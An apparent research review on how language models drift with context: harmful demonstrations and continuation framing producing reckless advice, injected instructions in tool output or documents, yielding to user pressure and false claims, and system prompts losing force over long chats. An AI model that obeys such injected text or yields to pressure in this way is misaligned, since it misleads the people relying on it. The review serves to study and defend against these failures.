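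The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect once the examples were labelled with their purpose. Even documents became dangerous when the prompt included a request to continue the pattern. Liu and colleagues call this continuation framing, where the prompt presents text as behaviour to continue rather than information to consult. Each row is based on 128 answers from a single set of examples, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large gaps between them.

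Harmful content was also necessary. When Liu and colleagues replaced the harmful documents with safe ones of the same length, none of the answers was misaligned, even with the request to continue. Harmful documents with the same request produced misaligned answers 54.3% of the time on both subjects.

A further test used real multi-turn histories instead of one long message. The harmful answers appeared either as the assistant's earlier replies or as the output of a software tool the model had called. The table gives the results for finance.

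| | No request to continue | Request to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, its own replies | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tool output | 0% | 44.8% |
| Grok 4.1, its own replies | 0% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4.1, tool output | 0% | 1.0% |

Gemini responded similarly to both kinds of history. Grok continued the pattern only when the text appeared as its own replies. The results for sports were similar, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

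The first column matters most for ordinary chats. Eight harmful replies from the assistant itself rarely affected answers to new questions when nobody asked the model to continue. Misleading replies did reverse Gemma's answers in the chakra conversation, but most of that reversal was confined to chakras and the model's identity, while Liu and colleagues looked for harm that spread to other subjects. Both results can hold because a model can keep giving false answers on one topic without giving worse advice on others.

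### Models that showed no gap

The effect depends strongly on the model. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the finance demonstrations and never after the documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a small gap after demonstrations of false beliefs but almost none after financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either condition. Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent gap, even with up to 128 demonstrations, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

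Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, so they could have missed a true rate of up to about one in ten. These models are also all at least a generation old. Still, a one-in-ten rate would be far below Gemini's 40.6% in the same short test.

More demonstrations didn't make Gemini worse. Its rate was about 40% with two, four or eight finance demonstrations, then fell to 7.8% with 64, as it refused more often. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the probability of a persona only rises as examples accumulate. The formula might still describe the persona itself if a long run of reckless advice also makes a model more likely to detect a harmful prompt. But Liu and colleagues used a single growing set of examples, so the particular examples they added could also explain the fall.

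### Using information and continuing behaviour

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a model could use the information in its context without continuing the behaviour shown there. If so, a developer could get adaptation without drift, at least for documents, by presenting every document as evidence.

One of their experiments comes close to the separability test. They put the harmful answers in a user message to Gemini, along with an instruction to continue the pattern and sometimes a false claim of authority. They then added a system message that labeled the block of text as untrusted evidence. Without the system message, between 40.0% and 56.2% of answers were misaligned. With it, none of the 105 answers in each of four conditions were misaligned.

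A companion task measured whether the model could still use the text. The block contained a verification code, and an attacker's instruction was meant to make the model report that the code was invalid. With the system message, Gemini gave the right code in all 64 trials of every condition. Without it, one attack reduced this to 15 out of 64. The system message therefore reduced drift and protected one form of adaptation, though finding a code in a passage is among the easiest ways to use information.

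A larger test used a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents, from which software retrieved eight for each question. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of the model's answers about finance and 2.6% of its answers about sports were unsafe. The rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5% when the model received the same documents with an instruction to follow the behaviour in them.

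The inference is much weaker for few-shot learning, because a demonstration is behaviour for the model to continue. A user who supplies eight product descriptions in a house style wants a ninth in the same style. If the software presented the first eight as documents to consult, the model might describe the style accurately and then write the ninth in its own style. In Lepori and colleagues' grid experiment, models continued a list much better from their own unfinished reply than from the user's message, which gives some reason to worry about this.

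Liu and colleagues' experiments don't measure whether framing documents as evidence also weakens few-shot learning. The results with safe documents show that a request to continue doesn't by itself make a model harmful, but the score recorded only whether answers were misaligned, not whether they picked up the documents' style. A direct test would replace the harmful answers with useful demonstrations, such as examples that teach made-up labels, and present them with the same framings. If the model learned the labels only under continuation framing, framing everything as evidence would prevent few-shot learning as well as misalignment.

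Instruction-following could also explain these results more simply. A request to continue the pattern, style and attitude of some text is an instruction, and a model that follows it will produce harmful answers from harmful text and safe answers from safe text. Liu and colleagues accept that this would explain their findings. If it does, the rates of 52.3% and 68.0% partly measure how often models follow instructions. The harmful answers might not count as drift if a user wanted to hear from a reckless character, but they clearly would if an attacker made the request without the knowledge of the person asking for advice.

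The effect of the plain demonstrations is harder to explain as a response to a request, since no sentence in them asked for imitation. But Gemini may still have inferred a request, because a series of examples with an empty space at the end is a familiar way of asking for another one, and the effect vanished when a label gave the examples a different purpose. Continuation framing would then be one instance of a broader ability to interpret requests, which a developer could hardly remove.

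No one has found a separate mechanism inside a model for taking up the role a conversation implies. In the open model gpt-oss-20B, Liu and colleagues found a direction that distinguished harmful text with a request to continue from other combinations of text and request. Steering against this direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, which was no better than steering along random directions.

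The evidence therefore fits the distinguishing-feature hypothesis better than the separate-mechanisms one. Gemini can distinguish text offered as evidence from text offered as a pattern to follow, and a developer can state which is intended. Stating the intended use helps with retrieved documents and tool output, much as openly fictional stories affected Gemma less than conversations did. It helps less with demonstrations, because useful and harmful examples have the same framing and differ only in content.

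Some models may already distinguish harmful demonstrations from useful ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ignored the harmful demonstrations, but developers routinely use demonstrations to teach such models a format or a task. If both models learned from useful examples in the same test, post-training would have taught them the difference without any special framing.

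## Weighing what the user says against stored knowledge

Labelling a document as evidence indicates how a model should use the text, but not whether the text is right. When a claim in the context contradicts something the model learned in training, neither should always take precedence. For example, a model trained before a change of government should accept a user's statement about who the new prime minister is, but not a claim that London is the capital of France.

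The better source can also change from one message to the next. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) describe a user who pastes in a newspaper opinion piece. The model should rely on the article when the user asks for its main argument, but if the user then asks for criticisms, the model should draw more on its stored knowledge, because the article may present misleading claims as fact.

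### Two rates

The two rates in the separability test also describe how a model handles these conflicts. Call the share of valid corrections it accepts *A* and the share of false claims it accepts *F*. With invented numbers, suppose developers try two interventions on the same model:

| | *A* | *F* | *A* − *F* | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 1.53 |
| General caution | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 1.37 |
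| Better discrimination | 90% | 15% | 75 points | 2.32 |

General caution halves the acceptance of false claims, but the model also misses more valid corrections. Only better discrimination avoids the trade-off.

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. Imagine that the model gives each claim a credibility score and accepts every claim above some threshold. If the scores of valid and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centres of the curves is:

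*d*′ = *z*(*A*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. Raising the threshold lowers both rates and leaves *d*′ unchanged. In the example, raising the threshold enough to cut *F* to 20% would have lowered *A* to 76%. The cautious model accepts only 70% of valid corrections, so it has also become slightly worse at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

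As with Lee's formula, the benefit of caution depends on the mix of cases. Here, caution helps only when fewer than half of the users' challenges are valid, while a better ability to tell valid challenges from invalid ones helps regardless of the mix.

### One false sentence

Earlier studies disagreed about how easily a document overrides stored knowledge. One found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, and another found that they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such studies often tested different situations. The first study swapped a name in an existing passage, which left clues that something was wrong, while the second used fluent new passages.

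Jeripity Venkata distinguishes three regimes. In the first, the model sees only a document, and the document's quality matters most. In the second, the model also has its own earlier answer to consider, and how well it knows the fact matters most. In the third, the model is told which source to use. To test this, Jeripity Venkata asked five models about 450 facts, such as who directed a film, and added a sentence with a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

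| | Sentence alone | Reminder of earlier answer, same turn | Earlier answer in a previous turn | Instruction to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

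Four of the five models followed the false sentence less often in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test with a reminder. Llama was the exception, and Gemini's drop was only about one point. The multi-turn prompt introduced the sentence with "New source disagrees", a warning the single-turn prompt lacked, and this may explain some of the drop. DeepSeek also gave neither answer about a quarter of the time in the multi-turn test, so part of its drop came from hedging.

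The models defended well-known facts more than obscure ones. In the multi-turn test, GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer for 94.6% of the most obscure facts and 71.0% of the best-known ones. (The paper's discussion of safety mistakenly gives 94.6% for the well-known facts.)

These figures overstate drift. Without a document, the models answered 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often replaced one wrong answer with another. It is reasonable for a model to accept a plausible sentence about an obscure film when it has no correct answer stored. All the added sentences were false, so the study measured only *F*, and it is unknown whether the multi-turn format also made models reject valid corrections.

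The last column, based on 100 of the facts, shows that GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini defer to a false sentence by default but can resist it. When told to use only the document, all five models did so every time. Either instruction works only if the person writing it already knows which source to trust.

### A dial for reliance on context

Minder and colleagues looked for where a model represents the choice between what the user says and its stored knowledge. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a false statement, a question about it, and an instruction to follow or ignore the statement. The model scored a point only if it answered correctly under both instructions. After fine-tuning, it did so 95% of the time.

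They then searched for a direction *u* in the activations that carried the instruction, and found one at layer 16. To steer the model, they removed whatever the activation *h* already had along this direction and put in a value *c* of their own:

new *h* = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u* + *cu*

Setting *c* to 6 made the model answer from the context, and setting it to −6 made it answer from stored knowledge. Without the instruction in the prompt, this control alone produced the right pair of answers 83% of the time. It also worked 73% of the time in the version without the fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning did not create the direction. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

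Minder and colleagues think that different mechanisms retrieve the two answers, because the answers became available at different layers. A shared control may therefore select between separate sources, which would combine parts of the separate-mechanisms and inseparability hypotheses.

The control determines which source the model uses, but it does not identify which source is right. The researchers chose *c* themselves, and every statement in the test was false. With *c* fixed at −6, the model would presumably ignore a valid correction as readily as a false claim. A separate mechanism would have to judge each claim and set *c* accordingly, which Minder and colleagues leave to future work. When Lee tried to strengthen only right answers, a moderately accurate classifier produced almost no gain, which shows how difficult this is.

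The control was also less effective when the model had to reason from the context. If a prompt contained the equation (5 + 1)/2 = 7, the model could copy the 7. If it contained only 5 + 1 = 8, the model had to work out the final answer, which it did less reliably.

### Evidence, pressure and phrasing

To judge better which user claims to accept, a model must respond more to the reasons for a claim than to the way the user makes it. Models have at least some of this ability. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, every model tested became, on average, more confident in a hypothesis after supporting results and less confident after contrary ones, though the size of these changes varied a lot between models.

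*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) compared the effects of evidence and social pressure. They wrote 36 scenarios about decisions in fields such as healthcare and finance, each in four versions. A version could include relevant evidence, a person pushing for a conclusion without adding any facts, both or neither. For evidence and for pressure, they calculated the chance that it moved an answer towards the favoured conclusion minus the chance that it moved the answer away.

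When Qwen3-8B was asked whether it supported a conclusion, evidence had an effect of 0.35 and pressure an effect of 0.12. When it was asked to recommend an action, pressure had an effect of 0.18 and evidence an effect of −0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The model's stated judgements could therefore depend more on evidence than on pressure while its advice still followed the pressure, and a test of stated judgements alone would not detect this.

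Guo and Cui also tried telling models to resist pressure, using 12 of the scenarios. In Gemma 3 12B, the instruction reduced the average shift in probability estimates toward what the person wanted by 9 points. But the average size of shifts in either direction grew by 7 points, because some estimates now moved away from what the person wanted. The model was still reacting to pressure, even though a measure of yielding would show an improvement. Adding an instruction to update on evidence worked better, raising Gemma's response to evidence under pressure by 23 points. The results for Qwen and Llama were too uncertain to show whether they also improved.

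The wording of a false claim also affects whether a model accepts it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested 18 open models. They counted a model as persuaded only if it both denied the true answer and affirmed the false one. Models were less likely to accept "The capital of France might be London" or "My brother believes the capital of France is London", which is sensible because these forms commit the speaker to less. But "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" was among the most persuasive forms, even though its condescending tone adds no evidence for the claim.

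Larger models and those with post-training accepted fewer of these claims. Du and colleagues used only false claims, so these models could be either better at telling true claims from false ones or more cautious about accepting any claim.

Rejecting a false claim can cause an error. If a user says they believe something and asks what they believe, the right answer is the belief they stated, even if it is false. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested this in ten open models. When users began with "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 points higher for true beliefs than for false ones. In many replies, the models checked the facts instead of answering the question, and forbidding fact-checking narrowed the gap. A model therefore has to use a false claim as information about the user without treating it as true.

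### Debate, persuasion and reading

The tests so far used short prompts. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied longer ones by asking a model a question, giving it a long task, and asking the question again. They used four kinds of task:

- **Debate:** two models that disagreed argued for ten rounds. They debated 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse.
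- **Persuasion:** one model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds with an assigned technique, such as giving facts, evoking empathy or naming respected supporters.
- **Reading:** a model read up to 80,000 words of a political text, then answered 51 policy questions. Seven of the 14 texts were conservative and seven progressive.
- **Research:** a model searched the web for material about one of the same texts and wrote a report.

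The table shows how often the stated answer changed. The persuasion figures are for the technique of giving facts.

| | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |
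| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Grok 4 changed an average of 27.2% of its answers across all 14 texts, with 34.2% changed after conservative texts and 20.2% after progressive ones. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes the 27.2% as the result of reading texts from the opposing side.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models' behaviour changed. For the debate questions, the model described what it would do, and another model judged which side that action favoured. For the policy questions, the model being tested completed a task with software tools, such as processing applications at a border checkpoint. Debate changed GPT-5's behaviour in 40.6% of cases and Claude's in 40.0%. GPT-5's behaviour changed less often than its stated views, while Claude's changed more often than its stated views. In the persuasion task, stated views changed mostly in the early rounds,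 while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on.

The tool tests are a rough measure of opinion. In one example, the judge counted the model's refusal to admit a traveller without documents as support for stricter immigration controls, but the model may just have been following the checkpoint's rules.

### How much of the shift was unwarranted?

Geng and colleagues' data aren't enough to calculate a percentage, because the moral and political questions have no agreed right answers and the paper reports no baseline for how often a model changes its answer when asked twice without a task in between. For the debates, the researchers also chose questions on which models disagreed, and a model's first answers to those may have been less stable than usual.

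The models also rated their agreement from 0 to 100, which helps separate large shifts from close calls. GPT-5's ratings moved an average of 29 points away from its initial side after debate, so random variation is unlikely to explain most of its shift. Grok's ratings moved 37 points away from its initial side after conservative texts but stayed about the same on average after progressive ones, so many of the answers that changed after progressive texts may have been close calls.

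Some of the changes may have been improvements. Claude often refused the requests in the safety debates, and Geng and colleagues think these refusals helped it persuade the other model that a request was harmful. If GPT-5 agreed to refuse a request that really was dangerous, the change was adaptation rather than drift.

Other results look more like drift. Naming respected supporters changed GPT-5's stated view 64.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for giving facts. The persuading model may have mixed in some real arguments, but the small difference suggests that GPT-5 gave a lot of weight to reputation. Most of the political texts were famous works by writers such as Burke and Marx. Their main arguments were probably in the models' training data, so reading them again should have supplied little new evidence.

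To find out which parts of the texts mattered, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each question, using ten questions and six of the texts. Grok changed its answer 90% of the time after the intact conservative texts, and still did so with 200 related sentences hidden. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information. However, Grok also changed its answer 90% of the time when given only the 50 most relevant sentences. The relevant sentences and the rest of the text each seem to have been enough on their own, so the test does not show that the specific arguments were unimportant.

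### Repeated pressure

A user who repeats a claim usually adds no evidence, but a model may respond as if each repetition were new evidence. In the earlier Bayesian example, one assertion by a user who is right 60% of the time raised the probability of "no" from 30% to about 39%. Nine repetitions by the same user should leave it at about 39%. If the model instead treated the ten statements as ten independent witnesses, it would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, raising the probability to 96%.

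A model that yields to 10% of a user's pushes, independently each time, will yield at least once in about 65% of conversations with ten pushes. A model that rarely yields in a single-turn test can therefore still be likely to yield at some point in a long conversation. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested persuasion over several turns in six models and found extreme compliance in the smallest, Llama 3.2-3B.

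Making a model more reluctant to change its answers would lower the chance that it yields each time a user pushes back, but a user with a valid correction would also have to repeat it more often. A better solution is for the model to recognise whether a message contains anything new. A repeated assertion would then count only once, and the model would still change its answer when the user showed the calculation.

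### Training models to revise their beliefs

In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) argue that current models face a trade-off between following real changes in a user's beliefs and resisting drift. Their benchmark covers up to 50 sessions with a simulated user and tests how well a model tracks the user's beliefs, not how well it revises its own. With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following revisions and 0.61 for resisting drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81 on the same measures.

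The other results don't fit a general trade-off. Among the five models that followed revisions least well, those with higher scores on one measure also had higher scores on the other. Across all seven models, the correlation was about +0.5. The drift formula is also flawed. It compares the direction the model's estimate moved with the direction the user's belief moved, in sessions where the user's belief should not have moved at all. If the belief stays exactly the same, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model does.

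Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, provide better evidence. They used puzzles in which software can calculate exactly what a model should believe after each turn. In one, the model sees triples of numbers, learns whether each fits a hidden rule, and lists the rules that remain possible. In another, it finds faults in a circuit from instrument readings. The puzzles test for three failures:

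- **Failed stay:** new evidence changes nothing, but the model gives a wrong list.
- **Failed update:** a correction to earlier evidence changes the right list, but the model doesn't switch to it.
- **Failed isolation:** the model gives the right list on its own but a wrong one when the user adds irrelevant pressure, such as an appeal to authority.

Xu and colleagues then trained models with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on how much the model's list overlapped with the correct one. The training examples included turns where the list should stay the same and turns where it should change, but no irrelevant pressure. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B on new puzzles. A puzzle counts as a failure if the model fails it in any of three attempts.

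| | Failed stay | Failed update | Failed isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule puzzles, original model | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Rule puzzles, with instructions for tracking beliefs | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Rule puzzles, after training on rule puzzles | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |
| Circuit puzzles, original model | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| Circuit puzzles, after training on rule puzzles | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |

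Instructions hardly helped, but training reduced all three failures, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of puzzle. A change of threshold alone could not do this, because a model that was only more cautious would miss more corrections. The result is a real example of the pattern in the last row of the table of invented rates, and it supports the distinguishing-feature hypothesis.

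Part of the improvement may come from better puzzle-solving. A model that never finds the right list fails both the stay and update tests, so learning to check rules more carefully would improve both scores. The isolation test is less open to this objection, because it counts only failures on puzzles the model solves without the pressure.

Xu and colleagues also steered the original model using the average difference between its activations and those of the trained model. On rule puzzles, this reduced failed stays by 79%, failed updates by 92% and failed isolation by 49%. On circuit puzzles, it reduced these failures by 13% to 24%. Steering can therefore do more than increase or decrease reliance on context, at least when the direction comes from a model that has learned to discriminate.

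The task is easier in the puzzles than in an ordinary conversation, because evidence arrives in a fixed format and the software flags corrections. A real user may mix a correction with a complaint, a preference and a guess. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out irrelevant text could become less responsive to legitimate feedback, an effect their puzzles do not measure.

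## Instructions that lose force as the conversation grows

In most of the failures described so far, a model gave too much weight to something in its context, such as an irrelevant name or a user's insistence. A model can also give too little weight to text that still applies. For example, a developer may use the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, to tell a model to answer in French. Forty turns later, the model may be answering in English, although nobody has withdrawn the instruction and the model still receives it with every message.

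### How accumulating text dilutes a system prompt

An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token *i* = e^(score of *i*) / sum over all earlier tokens *j* of e^(score of *j*)

An attention head's weights set how much information it takes from each token. Because the weights must add up to 1, each new token slightly reduces the weight on the others. Suppose a system prompt has 50 tokens with a score of 1.39 each, and all later tokens score 0. Since e^1.39 is about 4 and e^0 is 1, each prompt token gets about four times the weight of a later token. After *n* tokens of conversation, the prompt's share of the total weight is about 200 / (200 + *n*).

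| Tokens of conversation | System prompt's share |
|---|---|
| 200 | 50% |
| 800 | 20% |
| 1,800 | 10% |
| 9,800 | 2% |

The head could offset this dilution by scoring the prompt's tokens higher. At 9,800 tokens, a score of 5.28 would bring the share back to 50%. A small share may also be enough, since "answer in French" contains little information.

### Drift within eight turns

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how long instructions last in conversations between two copies of LLaMA-2-chat-70B, an open model from 2023 (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*). Each copy had a different system prompt. One might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. At each turn, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the reply, for instance by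 how likely it was to be in French.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts, covering languages, answer formats, characters and facts to memorise. Across 200 conversations, the model on average followed its prompt significantly less within eight turns. It also began to follow its conversation partner's prompt, which it could only infer from the partner's messages. They repeated the test without giving the partner a system prompt, and concluded that the partner's prompt did not explain the original drift.

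They suspected *attention decay*, a fall in the share of attention going to the system prompt. In one head of the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, this share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply by the next turn. Simple dilution would produce a smooth decline with every token, whether the model or the user wrote it, so the formula above doesn't explain this pattern.

Their own explanation is geometric. In a simplified transformer, the activations of tokens the model writes stay inside a narrow cone of directions set by the system prompt, while a user's words can point elsewhere and widen the cone. The argument about user text relies on conditions far from those of a real chat. One result assumes that the user's tokens point in random directions, and guarantees that the cone fills the whole space after about four tokens per dimension. For the 70-billion-parameter model,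 which has 8,192 dimensions, that is about 33,000 tokens, or eight times LLaMA-2's context window.

### Split-softmax and its cost

If the model pays too little attention to the system prompt, an obvious remedy is to make it pay more. Li and colleagues did this with *split-softmax*, which needs no training. If π is the system prompt's share of a head's attention, split-softmax replaces it with:

new share = π^*k*

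Here *k* is a number between 0 and 1, and smaller values have a stronger effect. The method then shrinks the weights on all other tokens in proportion, so that the total is still 1. With *k* = 0.5, the shares from the earlier example change as follows:

| Share before | Share after | Attention lost by every other token |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 41% |
| 20% | 45% | 31% |
| 10% | 32% | 24% |
| 2% | 14% | 12% |

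Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other methods on the 70-billion-parameter model. One repeated the system prompt during the conversation, a simple kind of goal reminder. The other, classifier-free guidance, predicts the next word with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods made the model follow its prompt more closely, but stronger settings lowered its score on the MMLU exam. For the same drop in score, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its prompt as the other two did.

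The MMLU score is a poor measure of how much split-softmax reduces adaptation, because the exam mostly tests stored knowledge. A correction the user has just made also loses attention under split-softmax, as the last column shows, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the model still accepts corrections. The benefit also does not prove that attention decay caused the drift, because more attention to an instruction might make a model follow it better whatever had weakened it. Split-softmax worked best early in the conversation and repeating the prompt worked better later, although a remedy for decay would be expected to help more as the conversation grows.

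### Later tests of standing instructions

Later work has mostly confirmed that instructions weaken and has complicated the explanation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a study by Robinette and colleagues (2026) in which compliance fell with conversation length across several model architectures. It also cites Patel and colleagues (2026), who argue that attention lacks "executive control", the ability to focus harder on a task as distractions accumulate. In the softmax example, this control would raise the prompt's score from 1.39 to 5.28 as the conversation grew.

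*IHDec* (2026) attributes the loss of force more to what the later text contains. It tested system instructions that conflict with the user's requests and found that models obeyed the system instructions less over several turns than in one. Obedience fell most when the user contradicted the system prompt twice. According to the paper, the history fills up with the format the user asked for, and the model continues the pattern. This would also explain why LLaMA-2 took up its partner's instruction.

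In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) gave models a character to play over long dialogues. The models stayed in character less well as the dialogues went on, especially when users were pursuing a task rather than talking to the character about itself. But their scores on IFBench, whose prompts each state their own constraints, mostly did not change significantly. The models could apparently still follow an instruction they had just received, even as they followed the one from the start of the conversation less closely.

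Two 2026 benchmarks differ on how soon instructions lose force. *SEQUOR* (2026) ran 50-turn conversations and found that compliance fell even when models had only one constraint to follow. When the user added or replaced constraints at random points, accuracy fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last. The best model, from Google's Gemini family, lost up to 12% in three test conditions but still did fairly well at turn 50.

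*ComplexIF* (2026) found no effect of conversation length between 4 and 10 user turns. The success rate rose by 0.53 points per turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so any fall over the six extra turns was probably no more than about two points. Compliance also did not consistently decline with the number of turns since the user stated a constraint. Newer models may follow instructions for longer than LLaMA-2, which drifted within eight turns, but the tests differ too much to be sure.

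### Tasks revealed over several turns

A model may also have to combine information from several messages, none of which is enough on its own. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split 600 test instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the user asks the question first and might mention the melting last. A model that answers just before that message would probably say three hours and then have to revise its answer.

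As a control, the researchers gave the models the same pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores on the four tasks that have a right or wrong answer.

| | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
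| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

Across 15 models and six tasks, splitting an instruction into pieces and revealing them over several turns lowered performance by an average of 39%. Giving all the pieces at once in a bulleted list kept about 95% of the original performance, so rewording and missing information explain little of the loss. Strong models lost about as much as weak ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

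Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model and divided the loss into two parts. *Aptitude* is the score in a good run (the 90th percentile), and *unreliability* is the gap between a good run and a bad one (the 10th percentile). Spreading a task over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. They conclude that the models mainly became less reliable.

That division is less informative when every run scores either 0 or 100. If a model's success rate falls from nine runs in ten to six, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 10 to 100, using the usual percentile interpolation. Almost any moderate fall in the success rate would therefore look like a loss of reliability. The result does show that the models could often still solve a task in some runs, so they had not lost the ability.

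Forgetting the earlier pieces explains only part of the loss, because repeating them all at the end did not fully restore the score. For GPT-4o, the repetition raised the average on the four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when the pieces came in one message, so it recovered a little over half of the loss. The rest presumably comes from other text in the conversation, including the model's own premature answers. Laban and colleagues also found that models relied too much on the first and last turns and neglected those in between, so the oldest text does not always lose the most influence.

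All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. *SEQUOR* and *ComplexIF* test newer models, but on standing constraints, so they can't show whether the 39% loss has since shrunk.

### Length or content

Several experiments help separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of text that conflicts with an instruction, and length alone rarely explains their results. If it did, irrelevant text should weaken the instruction about as much as conflicting text does.

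Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did much worse with two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three small models on yes/no questions after different kinds of added turns. The effect of a longer conversation depended on what the added turns contained, and accuracy sometimes rose.

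The most striking evidence against an effect of conversation length comes from Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*. They gave models 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, such as a project's codename. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, sometimes including false versions of the facts, and the model had to summarise the session or answer a question about it. DeepSeek still had all 12 facts right after 200 turns, and GPT-4o still had them right after 142, when the researchers stopped its run for lack of time. When the user tried to rename the project, GPT-4o pointed out the original codename and asked for clarification.

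But GPT-4o often repeated the facts word for word in its replies. By turn 142 it could have copied them from turn 141, so the test gives little evidence of whether text from the first turn still affects replies when it isn't repeated.

The stated lengths are also a problem. Ma and Liu assume about 500 tokens per turn, or 100,000 tokens over 200 turns. Messages averaging 600 words would come to roughly 160,000 tokens, even without the replies. If that exceeded DeepSeek's limit, the original facts might have dropped out of the context and survived only in its summaries. The study appears to report a single conversation per model, so it is useful only as a counterexample to the idea that long chats always make models forget.

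Length may matter more when a model has to reason. Ma and Liu contrast their result with work on long inputs by Du and colleagues (2025), who added irrelevant material or blank space to problems. Accuracy fell by 14% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve and repeat all the relevant information. These results suggest that a model can recite an instruction and still fail to apply it. A developer who checks a long conversation by asking the model what its instructions are could therefore miss this failure.

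### Companions that lose the thread

AI companions are a demanding case because a user may talk to the same character for months. In *Best Friends, Not Forever*, Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) audited four models with ANCHOR, a test that covers 2,008 simulated conversations and 27 personas. ANCHOR separately measures whether a companion keeps its persona and whether it remembers its history with the user.

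The models answered only 44.4% of the questions about the shared history correctly. On questions about the user's state, they did little better than guessing among four options. Venkit and colleagues separately measured how often the companions lost their personas, using a 102-item questionnaire and judgements of individual replies, but the two methods disagreed. The results also depended on the evaluator. No model reliably kept either its persona or its memory of the relationship, and none of the three memory settings consistently solved the problem.

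The audit used generated conversations, which may depend on earlier messages far more often than real ones do. For *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion. Only 3.4% of the people's messages depended on something said before the current exchange. When one did, the earlier message was typically more than 2,000 messages back. A companion that used only recent messages would nearly always have the context it needed, but it would fail in almost all of the few cases that depended on much older messages.

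### Why one setting cannot fix both errors

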